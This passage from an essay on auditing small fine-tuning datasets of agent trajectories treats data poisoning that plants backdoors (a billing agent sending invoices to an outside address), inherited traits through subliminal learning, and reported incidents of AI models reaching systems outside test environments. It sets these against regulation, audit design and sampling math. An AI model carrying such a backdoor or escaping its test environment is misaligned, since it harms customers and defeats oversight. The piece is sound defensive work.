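Testing the trained model for dangerous answers would probably miss the leak too. Egler and colleagues gave their auditing agent a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts on subjects such as malware and physical harm. With that benchmark as its only tool, the agent caught 19.4% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Those were attacks on safety training, which the benchmark is meant to measure. None of its prompts would show whether a billing agent sends invoices to the wrong address.

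A stricter check would inconvenience honest customers. Suppose a service handles 10,000 harmless fine-tuning jobs a month. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would have to investigate 500 of them, and at 1%, 100. Each investigation could delay a customer's product and might require an employee to read confidential data. I expect most services would keep their checks light for this reason, even if a better detector were available.

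None of these checks apply when a company downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on its own machines, which is probably where a small dataset has the most influence.

### What EU and US rules cover

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists broad types of text, such as software code and synthetic text, along with "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". It describes private third-party datasets that were not licensed from rightsholders as "covering diverse domains and content types". Developers have to name such datasets on the form only if they are already publicly known.

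The form is also designed for much larger datasets. Developers report the amount of text in one of three ranges, the smallest under a billion tokens and the largest over 10 trillion, and Opus 5 is in the largest. If 400 trajectories were as long as LIMI's, they would total about 17 million tokens, at most 0.00017% of the text that Anthropic reports. Many of the form's questions concern web crawlers and copyright, so it is of limited use to a security auditor.

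Anthropic states that some of the synthetic data came from its own unreleased models, which is relevant to the risk of inherited traits. These models could share starting parameters with Opus 5, and subliminal learning from number lists works best when models share them. An outsider can't investigate further without knowing which models they were and what they wrote.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for these developers. Anthropic has signed it, and its summary refers to the code's commitments on copyright. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic says that a single framework sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risks under both the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Such an assessment might cover tampering that gave a leading model a dangerous disposition, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover a small company's billing agent that leaks invoices.

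#### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed an AI safety accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses them independently, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

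The six companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In December they agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the team and the auditor will "monitor model safety". The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and they will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of that month.

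The pledges are voluntary. No date is set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

An auditor checking whether a company's training controls work could reasonably ask to see how the company vets its fine-tuning data. The accord allows this but doesn't require it. It covers only developers of frontier models, so data vendors and businesses that fine-tune someone else's model have made no commitments under it.

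Governments have also sought access to models. The US government signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

| Arrangement | Binding? | Main subject | Would anyone open the 400 trajectories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-content summary | Yes | Broad categories of data | No |
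| Fine-tuning service's checks | Set by the service | Customer's data and trained model | Software would, to look for misuse |
| White House accord | No | Whether safety controls work | Only if the auditor or company decided to |
| US government testing agreements | By agreement | Finished or nearly finished models | Probably not |

### Arguments over outside access

Companies have good reasons to keep these datasets away from outsiders. A specification and a few hundred accepted trajectories contain much of what a competitor would need to copy the work. Seventeen million tokens take up about 70 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. An auditor can read the files on the developer's machines but not be allowed to copy them. The auditor would still remember the general approach, so the contract should set how soon they may work for a competitor.

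Privacy is easier to protect than secrecy. An auditor needs to know which trajectories came from the same contributor but doesn't need anyone's name, so the vendor can supply pseudonyms. If one person has signed up under two names, though, only the vendor's identity checks can reveal it. The developer should remove customer records and passwords from the trajectories before training, whether or not there is an audit.

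Auditors can also become a point of attack. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reported that security incidents at three competing developers all involved one supplier. Mascellino describes incidents at these companies in which AI models reached systems outside their test environments. That is quite different from someone stealing a dataset from an auditor, but if one firm held copies of all three companies' fine-tuning data, a single break-in could expose all of it, much as the Mercor breach threatened several customers at once. Reading the data on the developer's machines reduces this risk too. The auditor should have read-only access, and the developer should check the hashes again afterwards.

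The main argument for outside auditors is that insiders have conflicts of interest. A vendor earns money from trajectories that its own reviewers accept. A training team wants better benchmark scores, and poisoned data can improve them, as it did for Boisvert and colleagues' shop agent. The conflict is worse if one supplier provides both the data and the tests, as Mercor plans to do for ordinary companies.

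Hiring an outside firm doesn't necessarily remove the conflict. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves open who is qualified to audit, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore fulfill the same pledge with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might review controls it helped design, or agree to a scope so narrow that customers mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound.

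She also argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. An audit of billing trajectories, for example, needs an accountant as well as a security specialist, who would notice an unfamiliar web address but might not notice that the agent had credited the wrong customer.

The most practical compromise is probably for the developer's own staff to do most of the reading while an outsider chooses and rereads a sample. The outsider then sees a small part of the data, and the staff can't predict which part.

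### An audit of 400 billing trajectories

Suppose again that ten contributors at two vendors recorded 400 trajectories of an agent correcting billing errors. Each trajectory has 50 tool calls and 42,400 tokens, the average length in LIMI. A company plans to fine-tune an open model on these trajectories.

Nobody has tested a complete audit of this kind. The reading times in the table come from arithmetic, and the other hours are estimates.

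| Step | Person-hours | Training runs | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign roles and agree on the scope | 8 | 0 | Judgment |
| Check hashes, signatures and rejected work | 8 | 0 | Mathematics for the hashes and signatures, judgment for the rest |
| Run automatic screens and follow up flags | 24 | 0 | Experiments, few of them on agent data |
| Read the agent's part of all 400 | 119 | 0 | Judgment, since nobody has measured how much readers notice |
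| Outside auditor reads 40 in full | 85 | 0 | Judgment |
| Train trial models | 16 | 6 | Experiments showing that results vary between runs |
| Test the trial models | 40 | 0 | Experiments on chat models, and an untested replay |
| Decide and sign | 8 | 0 | Judgment |
| Total | 308 | 6 | |

One person would need almost eight weeks for the audit. Recording the trajectories took 1,600 hours, at four hours each, so the audit would add about a fifth to the labor. It would also take about three times the minimum of a hundred-odd expert hours that Anthropic reports for the alignment assessment of Opus 4.8. The comparison is rough, but it shows how much a developer with many such datasets would have to rely on automatic tools.

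#### Separation of duties

Neither the people who chose the trajectories nor the vendors should decide whether the trajectories are safe, so that a lone engineer who wanted to tamper with the data would need an accomplice. In a small company, someone from the security or finance team could lead the audit and report to a manager who isn't responsible for the launch date.

The auditors should write down in advance which findings would block the release. Otherwise a team that has already announced a launch will be tempted to explain away an odd result. An unexplained outside address in a tool call is a good candidate for an automatic block.

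#### Sampling or full reading

Reading all 400 trajectories from beginning to end would take

$$400 \times 42{,}400 \times 0.75 \div 250 \div 60 \approx 848 \text{ hours}$$

at 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute. That is about 21 weeks for one person, or just over two hours per trajectory. The choice is between reading some trajectories completely and reading part of every one.

If m trajectories are poisoned, the auditors read a share f of the set, and a reader recognizes a poisoned trajectory with probability r, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

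$$P \approx 1 - (1 - f\,r)^m$$

If four trajectories in a dataset of 400 are poisoned, reading a random sample of 210 in full takes about 445 hours and gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the reader never misses. Reading only the agent's actions in all 400 takes about 119 hours, roughly a quarter of the time, assuming actions make up 14% of the text, as in the *SoFT* dataset. Even if the reader has only a 50% chance of recognizing each poisoned trajectory from its actions, the chance of finding at least one is 94%.

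The formula is too optimistic because it treats each poisoned trajectory as a separate chance to catch the attack. One attacker's trajectories may all use the same disguise, so a reader who misses one could miss all four. The 14% is probably also too low, since it excludes the teacher's reasoning.

The auditors can measure r, the share of faulty trajectories that readers catch. The audit lead adds ten trajectories with known faults to the readers' copy, without telling them which. If the readers find five, r is about 50%, though ten cases give only a rough estimate. The training software should accept only files covered by the signed hash tree, so these test files can't end up in the training set by mistake.

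The outside auditor can use a random sample of 40 trajectories to check whether the first readers were careful and whether the agent's part makes sense alongside the tool results they skipped. The sample is a poor way to search for poison, because it would include at least one of four poisoned trajectories only about a third of the time. The auditor should draw it after the company has signed the dataset, so that nobody can tidy up the sampled files beforehand.

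Auditors should run automatic screens, such as a list of every outside address in the tool calls, before they start reading the data. These screens take little effort and help auditors decide where to look first. Auditors should still read the data even if the screens find nothing.

#### Trial training and model tests

The company trains three trial models on the 400 trajectories and three more on a comparison set, ideally an earlier version that has already passed an audit. Like the controls Dang and colleagues used, the comparison models help separate the effects of these trajectories from the effects that any training on billing work would have. A company without an older set can use the original model for comparison, but the differences will be harder to interpret.

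The six runs take 210 updates in total, at 35 each. The trial must use the same learning rate and training method as the final run, because a backdoor that fails to take hold in a cautious trial could still appear after a more aggressive final run.

The auditors then replay the 20,000 recorded situations and compare what the trial models and the original model do. Software can pick out the steps where only the trial models contact an outside address or use an unexpected tool. If it flags 1% of the situations, a person has to examine 200, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes each.

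Testing for side effects requires questions on subjects the dataset doesn't cover. For its automated audit of Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave about 1,300 scenario descriptions to each of two investigator models, producing 2,600 sessions. A company with one billing agent could run perhaps a hundred scenarios and spend the remaining 23 hours reading the most worrying transcripts. Some scenarios should cover tasks outside the agent's official role, because users will probably ask for them anyway.

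Three trial models may not be enough to find an effect as erratic as the deletion habit in Dang and colleagues' student models. If one of the three behaves badly, the auditors should treat that as a real finding and train more models, rather than average it with the other two results.

If a test does find something, tracing it by leaving out one contributor at a time would add 30 runs.

A company that can spare only a week should probably skip most of the reading. In about 40 hours, it could check the hashes, list the outside addresses, train three trial models and follow up on the replay. It would be focusing on planted tool calls, the most damaging kind of poisoning for a billing agent, and accepting a greater risk of missing side effects.

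#### Sign-off and later edits

The lead auditor and the outside auditor should both sign the result. Their statement should include the root of the hash tree, the training settings and a hash of the model they tested. It should also list what they left out, such as the tool results that nobody read. Desai asks for this kind of disclosure because readers need to know a report's limits as well as its conclusions. The auditors can honestly state only that they found no backdoor by these methods, which doesn't prove that none exists.

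The final training run produces a new model, which may differ from the trial models. The auditors should repeat the replay on that model, in the compressed form that customers will use, before the company releases it.

Suppose an engineer replaces 12 trajectories a month later. The hash tree identifies them at once, and reading them in full takes about 25 hours. The other 388 don't need rereading, but the company has to train and test again because 12 new trajectories could be enough to plant a backdoor. With three new trial runs and the same tests, the second audit would take around 80 hours. Companies would do well to collect small edits and audit them together.

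Desai describes a new service from two organizations, AICPA and AIUC, that combines an established type of security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Regular testing is useful for an agent whose tools and websites keep changing. A fixed schedule is less suitable for the dataset, because an engineer could change a file the day after a test and the altered model could be in use for three months. A re-audit should start whenever the root of the hash tree changes. A new base model or learning rate should also lead to new trial runs and tests, though nobody would have to reread the trajectories.
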